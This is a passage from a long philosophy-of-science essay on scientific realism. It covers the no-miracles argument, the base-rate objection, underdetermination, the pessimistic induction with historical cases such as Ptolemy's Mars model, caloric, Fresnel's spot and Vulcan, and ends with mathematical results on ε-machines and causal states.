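One reason to believe only that a theory is empirically adequate, and not that it is true, is caution. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* describes truth as stronger than empirical adequacy, because a true theory must be adequate but an adequate theory may be false. A theory is therefore at least as likely to be adequate as to be true. However, adequacy is already a bold claim, since it covers every observable event, including future ones and ones nobody will ever look at. The most cautious belief would be that the theory fits the records so far. Van Fraassen needs a reason to go beyond the records but stop at the limits of human eyesight, and many philosophers doubt that eyesight matters so much.

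His position also leaves some questions about mechanisms open. He doubts claims about things too small or strange for anyone to perceive, but the water in a harbour and the wheels in a clock are observable. Even a constructive empiricist can therefore ask whether a model that predicts the tides describes the moving water correctly.

Van Fraassen replies to Putnam that successful theories are the ones that survived selection. A mouse runs from a cat because species that could not cope with their enemies have died out, and we don't need to suppose that the mouse correctly understands the cat as its enemy. Similarly, theories compete and scientists drop the ones that fail, so it is no surprise that the remaining ones succeed.

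Selection explains why the theories in textbooks have good records, but not why any one of them does or why it keeps passing new tests. The philosopher Peter Lipton compared selection to a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why every member has red hair, but not why a particular member does. Similarly, if 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right, but that person's chance on the eleventh toss is still one half, whereas good theories do far better than this on new tests.

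Van Fraassen can answer that the surviving theories are "the ones which in fact latched on to actual regularities in nature". A tide table does this, which is why it still works next year. This answer is less convincing when a theory succeeds with phenomena that played no part in its selection. If a formula selected for predicting harbour levels also gave the correct path of a satellite, a regularity in harbour levels would do little to explain the second success.

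Most philosophers favor scientific realism. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. Of the roughly 1,700 who answered the question about science, 72.4% accepted or leaned toward realism, 15.0% accepted or leaned toward anti-realism, and 12.8% gave some other answer. The survey did not collect their reasons, and those who replied may differ from those who did not. *Physicists' views on scientific realism* (2024) reports answers from 384 physicists and 151 philosophers. The physicists also leaned toward realism on average, slightly more than philosophers of science did, though their answers fell into five groups, one of which was instrumentalist.

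### The base-rate objection

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson objected that the no-miracles argument ignores how many theories are true to begin with. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) develops the objection with a medical example. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one will be ill. A positive result therefore means about a 2% chance of disease, although the test seems very reliable.

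The same can happen with theories. Suppose that scientists have 1,000 candidate theories, of which 10 are approximately true. All 10 succeed, and so do 5% of the 990 false ones, which is about 50. The chance that a successful theory is true is then

10 / (10 + 49.5) ≈ 17%

Nothing in this calculation denies that success favours truth. It raised the probability from 1% to 17%, but 17% is not enough for belief.

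The result changes when success means passing a riskier test. Suppose that only 0.1% of false theories would pass. Now about one false theory succeeds along with the 10 true ones:

10 / (10 + 0.99) ≈ 91%

A prediction might be this risky if a theory implied a number to three digits before anyone had measured it. Random guesses would get all three digits right about once in 1,000 times.

The table below gives the probability that a successful theory is true for several base rates, assuming that every true theory passes.

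| Share of candidates that are true | 5% of false theories pass | 0.1% of false theories pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 99% |

Magnus and Callender also show that the argument's premises can imply a base rate without stating it. In their version, a current theory has a 90% chance of being successful, true theories succeed 95% of the time, and false ones succeed 5% of the time. A successful theory is then true with probability 99.7%. But the overall success rate can only be 90% if about 94% of the theories are true in the first place, so the premise about how often theories succeed already contains most of the conclusion.

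Magnus and Callender argue that counting cannot establish the base rate, because nobody can list every theory that scientists ever considered in a field. Textbook theories are easier to list, but they have been through the selection process van Fraassen describes. Scientists chose them largely because they succeeded, so even the false ones will have good records.

They conclude that the realist faces a dilemma. If we know the proportion of true theories, we must already have independent grounds for thinking that a theory is very likely true, so the no-miracles argument is unnecessary. If we don't know the proportion, the argument needs an assumption that anti-realists reject.

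The claim that the argument would be superfluous seems too strong. Doctors who know that a disease affects one person in 1,000 still learn a lot from a good test. A realist also doesn't need to know the exact proportion. If only 0.1% of false theories pass a test, a theory that passes is more likely true than false as long as more than about one candidate in 1,000 is true. An anti-realist could deny even this, but it is a much weaker assumption than that most theories are true.

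The harder problem for the realist is to justify the 0.1%. People who devise rival theories know the earlier evidence and design their theories to fit it, so the predictions are not random. For example, in 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke proposed a theory of gravity with an adjustable constant. When the constant is large, the theory's prediction for how far the Sun bends starlight is almost the same as Einstein's. Measurements of that bending were much more likely to rule out Newtonian gravity than a rival of this kind. How impressive a success is depends on which false theories it is compared with, and nobody can survey the ones that no one has thought of.

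### Replies to the objection

Some realists deny that there is any fallacy. According to *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022), people commit it only when they ignore a base rate they have access to, and nobody has access to the proportion of theories that are true. This may be right about the word "fallacy", but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe a successful theory. Depending on which base rate in the table is correct, a theory that passes an easy test could have a 2% or a 69% chance of being true.

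Another reply limits the argument to theories that deserve a higher starting probability. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realists defend only well-established theories, so the proportion of truths among all current theories is irrelevant. This fairly describes what most realists believe, but if a theory counts as well established only because of its success, the realist is using the same evidence twice. The restriction helps if there are other reasons to trust the theory, such as independent measurements of the parts it describes.

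The philosopher Richard Boyd has argued that background knowledge provides such reasons. Scientists take seriously only the few hypotheses that fit what they already know about the world, so a much larger share of these should be true than of all possible hypotheses. For example, a doctor looking for the cause of a fever considers infections and drug reactions, not every fact about the patient's life. The reply works well when the background knowledge is secure, but when that knowledge consists of other theories about hidden things, an anti-realist will ask how anyone knows that those theories are true.

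Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, show that Howson's objection applies to only one of two versions of the argument. The other version starts from how often theories in a whole field succeed. Suppose that 30% of the serious theories in a field pass a test that true theories always pass and false ones pass 5% of the time. If p is the proportion of true theories, then

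0.30 = p + 0.05(1 − p), and so p ≈ 26%

A theory that passes is then true with probability 0.26/0.30, or about 88%. The realist estimates the base rate from the data instead of assuming it. This is the best reply to the statistical objection, but it requires a record of failed theories as well as successful ones, and the realist still has to justify the assumption that only 5% of false theories pass. If 30% of them passed, the same record would be consistent with none of the theories being true.

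Stathis Psillos, another realist, has pointed to cases in which people can properly ignore base rates. Dyck examines those cases in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* and finds that they do not rescue the argument. Realists can also give up the probabilities and say that truth is the best explanation of success. However, anti-realists doubt that the best explanation is a reliable guide to truth about things nobody can observe, so this version assumes much of what they dispute.

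### Underdetermination

Some false theories would pass every test that the true one passes. This problem, called underdetermination, exists whatever the base rate, because success raises the probability of the true theory and these false ones by the same factor.

Friedman himself gives an example. Suppose that a government taxes each item of some product by an amount t, and the price rises by exactly t. In a competitive market where each item costs c to make, the price is

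p = c + t

The price could also rise by t if a single firm controlled the market and demand had the right shape. Friedman doesn't specify the shape, but a demand of q = Ae^(−p/b) will do, where q is the quantity sold and A and b are constants. The firm's profit is (p − c − t) × q, which is largest when

p = c + b + t

Both models correctly predict the effect of any change in the tax, but they describe different markets. An investigator who can find out what the product costs to make can tell which model is wrong from the gap b between price and cost. Letting other firms into the market would also reveal which model is wrong, because competition would lower a monopolist's price but not a price that was already competitive.

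In other cases no such check exists. Van Fraassen's example is Newton's belief in absolute space. Newton's laws predict the same relative motions whether the solar system as a whole is at rest in that space or moving through it at a constant velocity. For some kinds of models, mathematicians have proved that no amount of data of a given type could distinguish between rival models.

Eliminating one theory may not establish its rival. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. The theory that light consists of particles had implied the opposite, and many physicists took the result to prove that light is a wave. Duhem replied that Foucault had tested a whole group of assumptions about particles and how matter affects them, so a physicist could keep the particles by changing another assumption. Light might also be something that neither theory described,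 such as the light quanta Einstein had proposed in 1905, the year before Duhem's book appeared.

Philosophers have offered several reasons for preferring one of the rivals anyway. Friedman suggests simplicity and fruitfulness, but admits that the choice must be partly arbitrary. Simplicity is weak evidence of truth because, as Crutchfield recognised, it depends on the language used to write the theory.

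Unification is a better reason, because a theory that uses the same parts to explain many phenomena is tested in many places. Magnus and Callender discuss a related argument about combining theories. When chemists find that something has a negative charge, physicists expect it to obey the laws of electricity. Combining the two theories makes sense if both describe the same real property. If each merely gives correct predictions in its own field, nothing guarantees that they will do so together. But scientists can't combine all their best theories. General relativity and quantum theory are both extremely successful, yet they treat space-time in incompatible ways.

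Future evidence may also distinguish between theories that seem equivalent now. In 1991 Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin pointed out that what a theory implies about observations depends on the instruments and other theories available at the time. Better instruments can therefore produce evidence that favors one theory over another, though this does not help someone who has to choose one today.

Underdetermination is more convincing as a warning about particular cases than as an argument against all knowledge of hidden things. Endless rival theories also fit any set of past observations but disagree about future ones, so anyone who accepted the general argument would have to doubt ordinary predictions too. In particular cases, the rivals often have much in common. Both versions of Newton's theory imply the same forces and relative motions, and a realist can believe in those without deciding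 whether the solar system is at rest.

### Belief in entities and belief in theories

Magnus and Callender recommend arguing about particular things, such as atoms or neutrinos, instead of about science in general. In such cases, scientists can often measure the base rates they need. For example, when physicists looked for the W boson, a particle that carries the weak force, they could use independent knowledge of other particles to estimate how often ordinary collisions would produce a similar signal.

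Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) goes further and makes manipulation the main evidence that something exists. In one of his examples, physicists at Stanford in the 1970s tested whether a force inside atoms treats left and right differently. They built a gun that used laser light to knock electrons out of a crystal, most of them spinning in a chosen direction, and fired them at a target. Reversing the spin changed the number that scattered by about one part in 10,000.

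The builders relied on electrons' behavior to investigate something else, not to test whether electrons exist. The gun worked only because they could control the electrons' charge and spin. Hacking argues that such use is the best reason to believe in electrons. He adds that members of the same team may use different, even incompatible, models of the electron for different parts of the apparatus, so their success does not support any one complete theory.

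The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (not the Cartwright of *Oceanic Tides*) reached a similar view in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). When the leaves of her lemon tree turned yellow and fell, she suspected that water had collected at the bottom of its barrel. She drilled a hole, and foul water ran out. Her explanation could be right only if the water was there. She argues that a general law, by contrast, can organise many facts without being literally true of any of them. For instance, the law of gravity gives the wrong motion for two charged bodies because electrical forces also act on them.

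Entity realism fits well with the idea that interventions reveal mechanisms, because someone with a wrong account of a hidden entity is unlikely to be able to design a working device that depends on several of its properties at once.

People can control something and still be wrong about what it is. In the eighteenth century, experimenters stored electricity in glass jars, passed it along wires and released it in sparks, and many believed they were handling a weightless fluid. Their success was good evidence that something moved along the wire and could be stored, but not that it was a fluid. Experimenters also need some theory to say what they are manipulating at all. Successful manipulation supports the belief that something exists with the properties the device relies on, but it gives much less support to the rest of the theory about it.

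### Idealised models

An idealised model leaves out or deliberately falsifies details of its target. Examples include Friedman's vacuum and a gas whose molecules have no size and never attract each other. Such models are a problem for the no-miracles argument because they succeed even though scientists know they are false, and nobody calls their success a miracle. They are also a problem for instrumentalists because scientists can often explain why a particular falsehood does no harm, and that explanation is a claim about how the target really works.

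Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), discuss a model of fluid flow in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid, one step at a time. When particles meet, they change direction according to rules that preserve their number and total momentum. Although no real liquid resembles this, the flow obeys the standard equations of fluid motion when a computer averages over many particles. In a pipe, it moves fastest in the middle and slows toward the walls, as water does.

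Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation comes from showing that most microscopic details make no difference to the large-scale flow, so that water, oil and the particles on the grid all behave alike. In their view, the model does not explain the flow by resembling water. The philosopher Marc Lange replied in 2015 that the model still shares important features with real fluids. On either account, the model's success is poor evidence for hopping particles, but much better evidence that conservation of momentum matters to the flow and that the shape of the molecules does not.

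In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues more broadly that idealisations are everywhere in science, that scientists often have no plan to remove them, and that this is not a failing. People want to understand causal patterns, but the world contains far more of them than anyone can grasp at once. Treating molecules as points helps people see how pressure depends on temperature and volume in many gases. She concludes that science aims at understanding more than at truth. A realist could accept most of this and add that the model helps only because the pattern is real.

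Telling which parts of an idealised model are responsible for its success is difficult in practice, but researchers can sometimes find out by changing the parts one at a time. An early version of the fluid model used a square grid, and its large-scale flow wrongly depended on the direction of the grid lines. In 1986 Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau showed that a hexagonal grid removes the error. Changing the collision rules while conserving momentum mostly just makes the simulated fluid thicker or thinner.

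## The historical record of successful theories

The no-miracles argument depends on how often false theories succeed. Old theories offer some evidence about this, because scientists now have good reason to think many of them were wrong.

### The pessimistic induction

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, made the best-known use of this evidence. He treated realism as a hypothesis that the history of science could refute. In steps, his argument is:

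1. Realists infer from a theory's success that it is approximately true.
2. A theory can't be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. If there were nothing like genes, no theory of genes would be close to the truth.
3. Many past theories succeeded although, as far as anyone can now tell, their central terms referred to nothing.
4. So success is weak evidence of approximate truth, for present theories as well as past ones.

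Philosophers call this the pessimistic induction, and some draw the stronger conclusion that most current theories are probably false.

For step 3, Laudan lists twelve theories, including the four humours of ancient medicine, phlogiston in chemistry, caloric in the study of heat and the ether in optics. He guesses that for every successful theory whose terms refer to something, one could find six whose terms do not. He did not count them, and he admits that a proper test would need a much more extensive search of the record. To count as successful, a theory need only have worked well in a variety of explanations and led to some confirmed predictions, so his list includes both the humours and the wave theory of light.

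A theory can also be unsuccessful even when its central claim is right. Laudan points out that Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents did badly for some thirty years, while geologists who thought the continents stayed put had a successful science.

Even if the ratio of six to one is right, success could still be a good test of truth, as the philosopher Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001. This is the base-rate problem again. Suppose that one candidate theory in 100 is true and that every true theory succeeds. If six false theories succeed for every true one, then only about 6% of false theories succeed. To learn more, we need to look at what succeeded and why.

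### Ptolemy's model of Mars

In the second century, Claudius Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions from a model with a stationary Earth. In this model, Mars moved around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved around a large one, the deferent. The Earth was off the deferent's centre. The equant, the same distance from the centre on the opposite side, was the point from which the epicycle's centre would appear to move at a constant rate.

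Ptolemy's model of Mars worked very well. Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, report that earlier models were wrong by several degrees about the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, and that the equant removed these errors. Some fifteen centuries later, Kepler's ellipses improved the accuracy by only 8 arcminutes as measured from the Sun, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

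Yet Mars has no epicycle, and the Earth moves. Díez and colleagues explain the success by turning Kepler's model into Ptolemy's one step at a time. The main step uses the fact that arrows can be added in either order:

(Earth to Mars) = (Earth to Sun) + (Sun to Mars) = (Sun to Mars) + (Earth to Sun)

If the arrow from the Sun to Mars comes first, it traces the deferent, and the arrow from the Earth to the Sun traces the epicycle. So Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars was really the Earth's orbit. He made its radius 0.658 times the deferent's, close to the actual ratio of the Earth's orbit to Mars's, which is 0.656.

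The equant worked because a planet that obeys Kepler's laws moves at a nearly constant rate as seen from the empty focus of its ellipse. The largest error in treating the rate as constant is about e²/4 radians, where e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mars e is 0.093, so the error is about 7.5 arcminutes, which is nearly all the accuracy Kepler gained.

Ptolemy's model also correctly implied that Mars is closest to the Earth, and so brightest, in the middle of a backward loop. Carman and Díez (2015), in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?*, argue that he did not use this fact to build the model. Díez and colleagues add that the model implies Mars is brighter in some loops than in others, which they think nobody could have seen without a telescope. That seems wrong, since Mars is about five times as bright in its closest loops as in its most distant ones. Their case therefore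 depends on the historical evidence about what Ptolemy used to build the model.

### Caloric and the speed of sound

Around 1800, many scientists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, whose particles repelled one another. One of the theory's apparent successes concerned the speed of sound. Newton had derived that speed from the pressure P and density ρ of air:

v = √(P/ρ)

Newton calculated the speed of sound as 979 feet per second, but good measurements gave 1,142. Finn (1964), in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, recounts that Newton then arrived at exactly 1,142 by supposing that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly and that water vapour accounts for the rest of the difference.

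By 1802 Laplace had found the real reason. A sound wave squeezes the air so quickly that the heat has no time to escape. The air gets warmer, its pressure rises further, and the wave travels faster:

v = √(γP/ρ)

Here γ is the heat needed to warm the air at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume.

In 1816 Laplace used his theory of caloric to work out γ, the ratio of air's specific heats at constant pressure and constant volume, from an experiment by François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard. They had found that air at 36% higher pressure gave off 24% more heat for the same volume. Laplace took γ to be 0.36/0.24, or 1.5, and calculated a speed of sound of 345 metres per second. The measured speed was 337, so he was within 2.5%.

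However, the experimenters had made a mistake. According to Finn, they should have found 36% more heat, not 24%. Laplace's reasoning would then have given a γ of 1 and no correction to Newton's formula, so the agreement was an accident. By 1822 Laplace had also devised a different theory of caloric that fitted the same faulty data.

In 1823 Laplace used a direct measurement of γ, 1.3748, to calculate the speed of sound as 337.7 metres per second, within 1% of a new measured value of 340.9. The calculation hardly depended on what heat was. Physicists later concluded that heat is not a substance, but they kept his explanation of sound.

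A formula could also give an accurate result by coincidence. In 1830 John Herapath, who rejected Laplace's explanation of the speed of sound, put an extra √2 under the root in Newton's formula and came closer to the measured speed than Laplace had. His result was close because √2 is about 1.41, and the true value of γ, the factor in Laplace's correction, is about 1.40.

### Fresnel's bright spot

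In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a prize competition at the French Academy of Sciences with a theory that light consists of waves. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who preferred the particle theory, worked out from Fresnel's theory that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd. François Arago tried the experiment and saw the spot. Laudan considers this as clear a case of empirical success as any.

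The spot appears because every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow. Waves that pass the edge on all sides therefore arrive in step and reinforce one another.

Fresnel thought light waves travelled through an ether, a material medium that filled all of space, but no such medium exists. In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light is a changing electric and magnetic field, and after Einstein physicists stopped assuming that the field needed a medium.

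This is the most serious of the three cases for a realist. The prediction was surprising, nobody had built the theory to fit it, and a judge who wanted the theory to fail had derived it. Still, the calculation required only waves that add and cancel. Fresnel did not have to change the prediction of the spot when he decided in 1821 that the ether vibrates across the ray and not along it.

### Neptune and Vulcan

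The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice inferred an unseen planet from an unexplained motion. By 1845 Uranus was about two arcminutes from the position predicted in astronomical tables. Le Verrier assumed Newton's law of gravity was correct and calculated where another planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the calculated position. A random guess along the planets' path through the sky would come that close about once in 180 tries.

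Le Verrier was much less accurate about the planet itself. He put its average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's, when it is 30, and its mass at about twice the real value. The errors partly cancelled, because a heavier planet farther away can pull about as hard as a lighter one closer in.

The other anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun slowly shifts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Newton's theory explains 531 arcseconds per century of this motion, mostly by the pull of the other planets. In 1859 Le Verrier found that the observed motion exceeded his calculation by 38 arcseconds per century, which Simon Newcomb later revised to 43. Le Verrier proposed a planet, or a group of small bodies, even closer to the Sun. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun's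 face, and it was named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it during eclipses for decades, but it does not exist.

In 1915 Einstein explained the motion without a planet. In general relativity, each orbit turns by an extra angle of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e its departure from a circle. For Mercury this is about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury goes around 415 times in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

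The same formula shows why Le Verrier's reasoning had worked for Uranus. The relativistic effect on Uranus's orbit is only about 0.002 arcseconds per century, far too small to matter, so an unseen planet was the only thing missing from the calculation. For Mercury, much closer to the Sun, the error in Newton's law was as large as the anomaly. Le Verrier could not have learned this from his success with Neptune, which had tested the law only where it was almost exactly right. In both cases, a search for the planet settled the question.

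### Counting only new predictions

Many realists reply to Laudan that a theory counts as successful only if it predicts facts that nobody used to build it. This rule removes much of his list. Physicians who explained a recovery by the balance of humours, for example, rarely made predictions that could have proved them wrong.

The rule also weakens the case of caloric, since experimenters had measured the speed of sound long before Laplace explained it. His explanation did lead to one new prediction, Poisson's 1807 calculation that squeezing air by 1/116 of its volume would warm it by one degree, which is close to the modern value. But Poisson derived it from the measured speed of sound, so the credit belongs to the idea that squeezed air warms up, not to caloric.

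Fresnel's spot passes easily. So does Ptolemy's prediction about brightness, if Carman and Díez are right about the history, but that prediction was much easier to get right. Mars could only get brighter, get dimmer or stay the same during a backward loop, so a wrong model had a fair chance of predicting the outcome correctly.

Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, added new cases to the debate. One that he and others discuss is the Titius-Bode law, an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance:

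distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

For n = 6 the law gives 19.6, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2. For n = 3 it gives 2.8, where nobody knew of a planet, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the dwarf planet Ceres at that distance. The next value after Uranus is 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1. Le Verrier had used the law as a starting point, which helps to explain why he put Neptune too far away. The law made two accurate new predictions without any account of why the planets should be spaced that way, so even two in a row don't guarantee that anyone has found a mechanism.

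### Crediting the parts that did the work

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed a more selective form of realism in the 1990s. They argue that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it, and that later theories have kept those parts. Vickers has since proposed a test under which a hypothesis deserves no credit for a successful prediction if it contributes only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough to make the prediction.

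By this test, the spot does not support Fresnel's ether, because "light travels as waves that add and cancel" is enough to predict it. Laplace's result of 1823 does not support caloric either, because it needed only the claim that the heat stays in the squeezed air. Philosophers still disagree about the rest of the caloric theory. Chang (2003) argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, contrary to Psillos, that beliefs about caloric as a material substance were central to the theory's successes. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, thinks basic standards of historical accuracy can decide the dispute.

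Ptolemy's model is a harder case for the selective realist. Díez and colleagues accept that Kepler kept some of Ptolemy's numbers almost exactly, including the sizes of the two circles and the average rates of motion. But in Ptolemy's model both circles belonged to Mars, and in Kepler's one of them is the orbit of the Earth. They conclude that no part of Ptolemy's account is both similar enough to Kepler's and sufficient for the prediction. The ratio between the circles was correct and accounted for much of the model's predictive success, so a realist could credit the ratio alone, but doing so would mean giving up the claim that a model's success shows what its parts are.

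Kyle Stanford, a philosopher, objects that selective realists rely on hindsight. He says they use current science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it succeed, so the match between the two is unsurprising. Psillos replies that scientists can identify the source of a success separately. Einstein, for example, assumed that Newton's law accounted for 531 arcseconds of Mercury's motion, and then required his own theory to reproduce that law as an approximation.

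This answers the objection for Newton's theory but not for the ether. Laudan recalls Maxwell saying, in effect, that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Maxwell knew the equations of light as well as anyone, yet he credited the part of the theory that physicists later dropped. Selective realism is therefore more useful for explaining past successes than for deciding what to believe now.

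Scientists can get better evidence by finding a test that depends on the doubtful part of a theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for a change in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion through the ether. They expected their pattern of light and dark bands to shift by 0.4 of a band's spacing and found less than a twentieth of that. Seventy years of success with reflection and shadows had not tested the ether in this way.

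### Crediting the equations

John Worrall suggested in 1989 that realists should believe a theory's equations and not its account of what the world contains. He was reviving an idea of Henri Poincaré's, and the view is now called structural realism. The main example is Fresnel's treatment of reflection. For light polarised at right angles to the plane in which it travels, the reflected wave has a height, relative to the incoming one, of

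sin(i − t) / sin(i + t)

where i is the angle at which the light strikes the surface and t the angle at which it continues inside. Maxwell's theory gives exactly the same equation. With the companion equation for the other polarisation, it tells an optician how much light a lens will reflect, whether or not there is an ether. Ordinary glass reflects about 4% of light that strikes it head-on.

The example is unusually favourable. Laplace's formula for sound also survived unchanged, but Einstein kept Newton's law only as an approximation. Díez and colleagues argue that Ptolemy's and Kepler's systems do not share enough structure under any existing definition of the term.

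Structural realism also faces a logical difficulty, which the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928. Suppose someone claims only that some hidden things are related in a certain pattern. If there are enough things, one can always pick out relations among them that have the pattern, so the claim adds almost nothing to what people can observe. To say more, structural realists have to specify which relations they mean, and so must claim some knowledge of what the equations are about.

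Even where structural realism works, it gives only part of what people want from a mechanism. Fresnel's equations correctly predict what happens to light if someone tilts the glass or replaces it with diamond, but they do not show what is moving, and Fresnel was wrong about that.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Stanford's own argument against realism, published in 2006, concerns scientists more than theories. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every alternative they can think of. But he argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence just as well and that later scientists accepted. Today's scientists are probably no better at this, so current theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has imagined.

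For example, Le Verrier's contemporaries could imagine a hidden planet, Vulcan, or a cloud of small bodies as the cause of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2, which would also account for the anomaly. Each idea was reasonable, but nobody was in a position to propose curved space-time, so ruling out Vulcan could not have established Hall's law.

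The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the argument is effective only if the unimagined theories would be radically different from current ones. This reply supports trusting a theory's quantitative predictions more than its account of the mechanism. General relativity kept Newton's law as a very good approximation for most of the solar system. An astronomer in 1859 would have been right to believe that planets attract one another almost exactly as Newton said, but wrong to believe that gravity was a force acting across empty space.

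### Attempts to sample the record

Laudan and his critics chose their examples, so neither side can say how often successful theories turn out to be false. To find out, Moti Mizrahi collected 124 mentions of theories from reference works in 2013 and picked 40 at random. He judged that 72% were still accepted, 15% had been abandoned and 12% were under debate. Mizrahi (2017), in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, uses data from JSTOR, a large archive of journals, to argue that random samples do not contain significantly more abandoned theories than accepted ones.

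Random selection was an improvement, but it can't correct a biased source. Reference works mostly describe what people still believe, so a sample drawn from them will tend to underestimate how often theories fail. Theories that scientists accept today may also fail later. Mizrahi counted whether theories were accepted, not how well they predicted, so his percentages do not show how often successful theories are true.

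Ludwig Fahrbach (2011) argued from the growth of science instead. The number of scientific papers has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so the theories on the pessimists' lists come from roughly the first 5% of all scientific work. He argues that hardly any of the most successful theories of the last 50 to 80 years have been abandoned. Brad Wray replied that someone in 1950 could have said the same about the period since 1890. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the evidence for general relativity is far better than the evidence for Aristotle's crystalline spheres ever was. That is true, but it is a reason to examine the evidence for each theory rather than rely on a count of papers.

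A better sample would start from all the theories in the textbooks of some past year, such as 1900. Judges who did not know what happened later would rate how well each theory had predicted new facts, and others would then check which parts survived. This would be difficult, partly because few competent judges don't already know the history of their subject, and partly because there is no common scale for ranking different kinds of success. Ptolemy matched a planet's path to within a fraction of a degree, Laplace calculated the speed of sound to within 1%, and Arago observed a predicted bright spot that could have turned out to be absent.

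Historical cases can refute a general claim more easily than they can show how often successful theories turn out to be false. Fresnel's spot, however unusual a case, shows that a theory with a false account of what is moving can make a striking new prediction. In *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, Ruhmkorff thinks it more promising to estimate rates one field at a time, and gives the example of recent doubts about the reliability of medical research. In that field, at least, investigators can repeat studies of the same kind and count how many of the original results hold up.

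## Mathematical results on when prediction fixes structure

Historians can rarely say how much a theory's success revealed about the underlying mechanism, because nobody can list all the false theories that would also have succeeded. Mathematicians can avoid this difficulty by specifying the rules of a process, assuming a perfect predictor of it, and proving what the predictor must have in common with those rules.

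Much of this work belongs to the theory of ε-machines that Crutchfield began. The theory concerns processes that produce a series of symbols, such as 0s and 1s.

### Causal states

*Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) describes a simple example called the Even Process. In one version, a device repeatedly tosses a fair coin and prints a 0 on heads and two 1s on tails, so every run of 1s has an even length.

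Predicting this device requires knowing only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If it is even, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is odd, the device is halfway through a pair, and the next symbol must be 1.

These two groups of pasts are the causal states of the process. In general, two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

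past ~ past′ if P(future | past) = P(future | past′) for every future

The ε-machine consists of the causal states and the transitions between them. Here the even state leads back to itself when the device prints a 0 and to the odd state when it prints a 1. The odd state always leads back to the even state.

No look-up table of recent symbols can do as well. If a table covers the last ten symbols and all ten are 1s, it can't show whether the run began an even or an odd number of steps ago. A longer table makes this problem rarer but doesn't remove it. In this case, finding the structure improves both the forecast and the understanding.

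The statistical complexity of a process is the average amount of information stored in its causal states, in bits:

C = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the time that the process spends in state i. The Even Process spends two-thirds of its time in the even state and one-third in the odd state, so C is about 0.92 bits. A fair coin has a single causal state, because no past helps to predict it, and so its statistical complexity is zero. The signal that alternates between 0 and 1 has two equally common causal states and stores 1 bit. Statistical complexity therefore measures how much of the past matters, not how random the output is.

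### The best predictor

In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of summarising the past. Any summary sorts pasts into groups. Let R be the groups of some rival summary, S the causal states, and H the uncertainty that remains about the future, in bits. The first theorem is

H[next L symbols | R] ≥ H[next L symbols | S], for every R and every L

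No summary of the past predicts the future better than the causal states. The whole past contains everything a forecaster can use, and the causal states discard only those differences between pasts that are irrelevant to predicting the future.

The second theorem is that every summary that predicts as well as the causal states stores at least as much information:

C(R) ≥ C(S)

A rival model that groups pasts from two causal states together combines two different forecasts into one. To predict equally well, it must keep each of its groups inside a single causal state. For example, a forecaster of the Even Process could count the 1s since the last 0 in fours instead of twos. The four groups would store about 1.84 bits instead of 0.92 without improving the forecasts.

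The third theorem is that any rival that predicts as well as the causal states and stores no more information must be the causal states under different names, except perhaps for some pasts whose total probability is zero.

These theorems solve one form of underdetermination by showing that any two smallest perfect predictors of the same process are the same predictor. The theorems also avoid Crutchfield's problem that a model's size depends on the language someone writes it in, since C depends only on how often the process visits each state. But they compare only ways of sorting past observations, and a mechanism may have parts whose condition nobody can work out from those observations.

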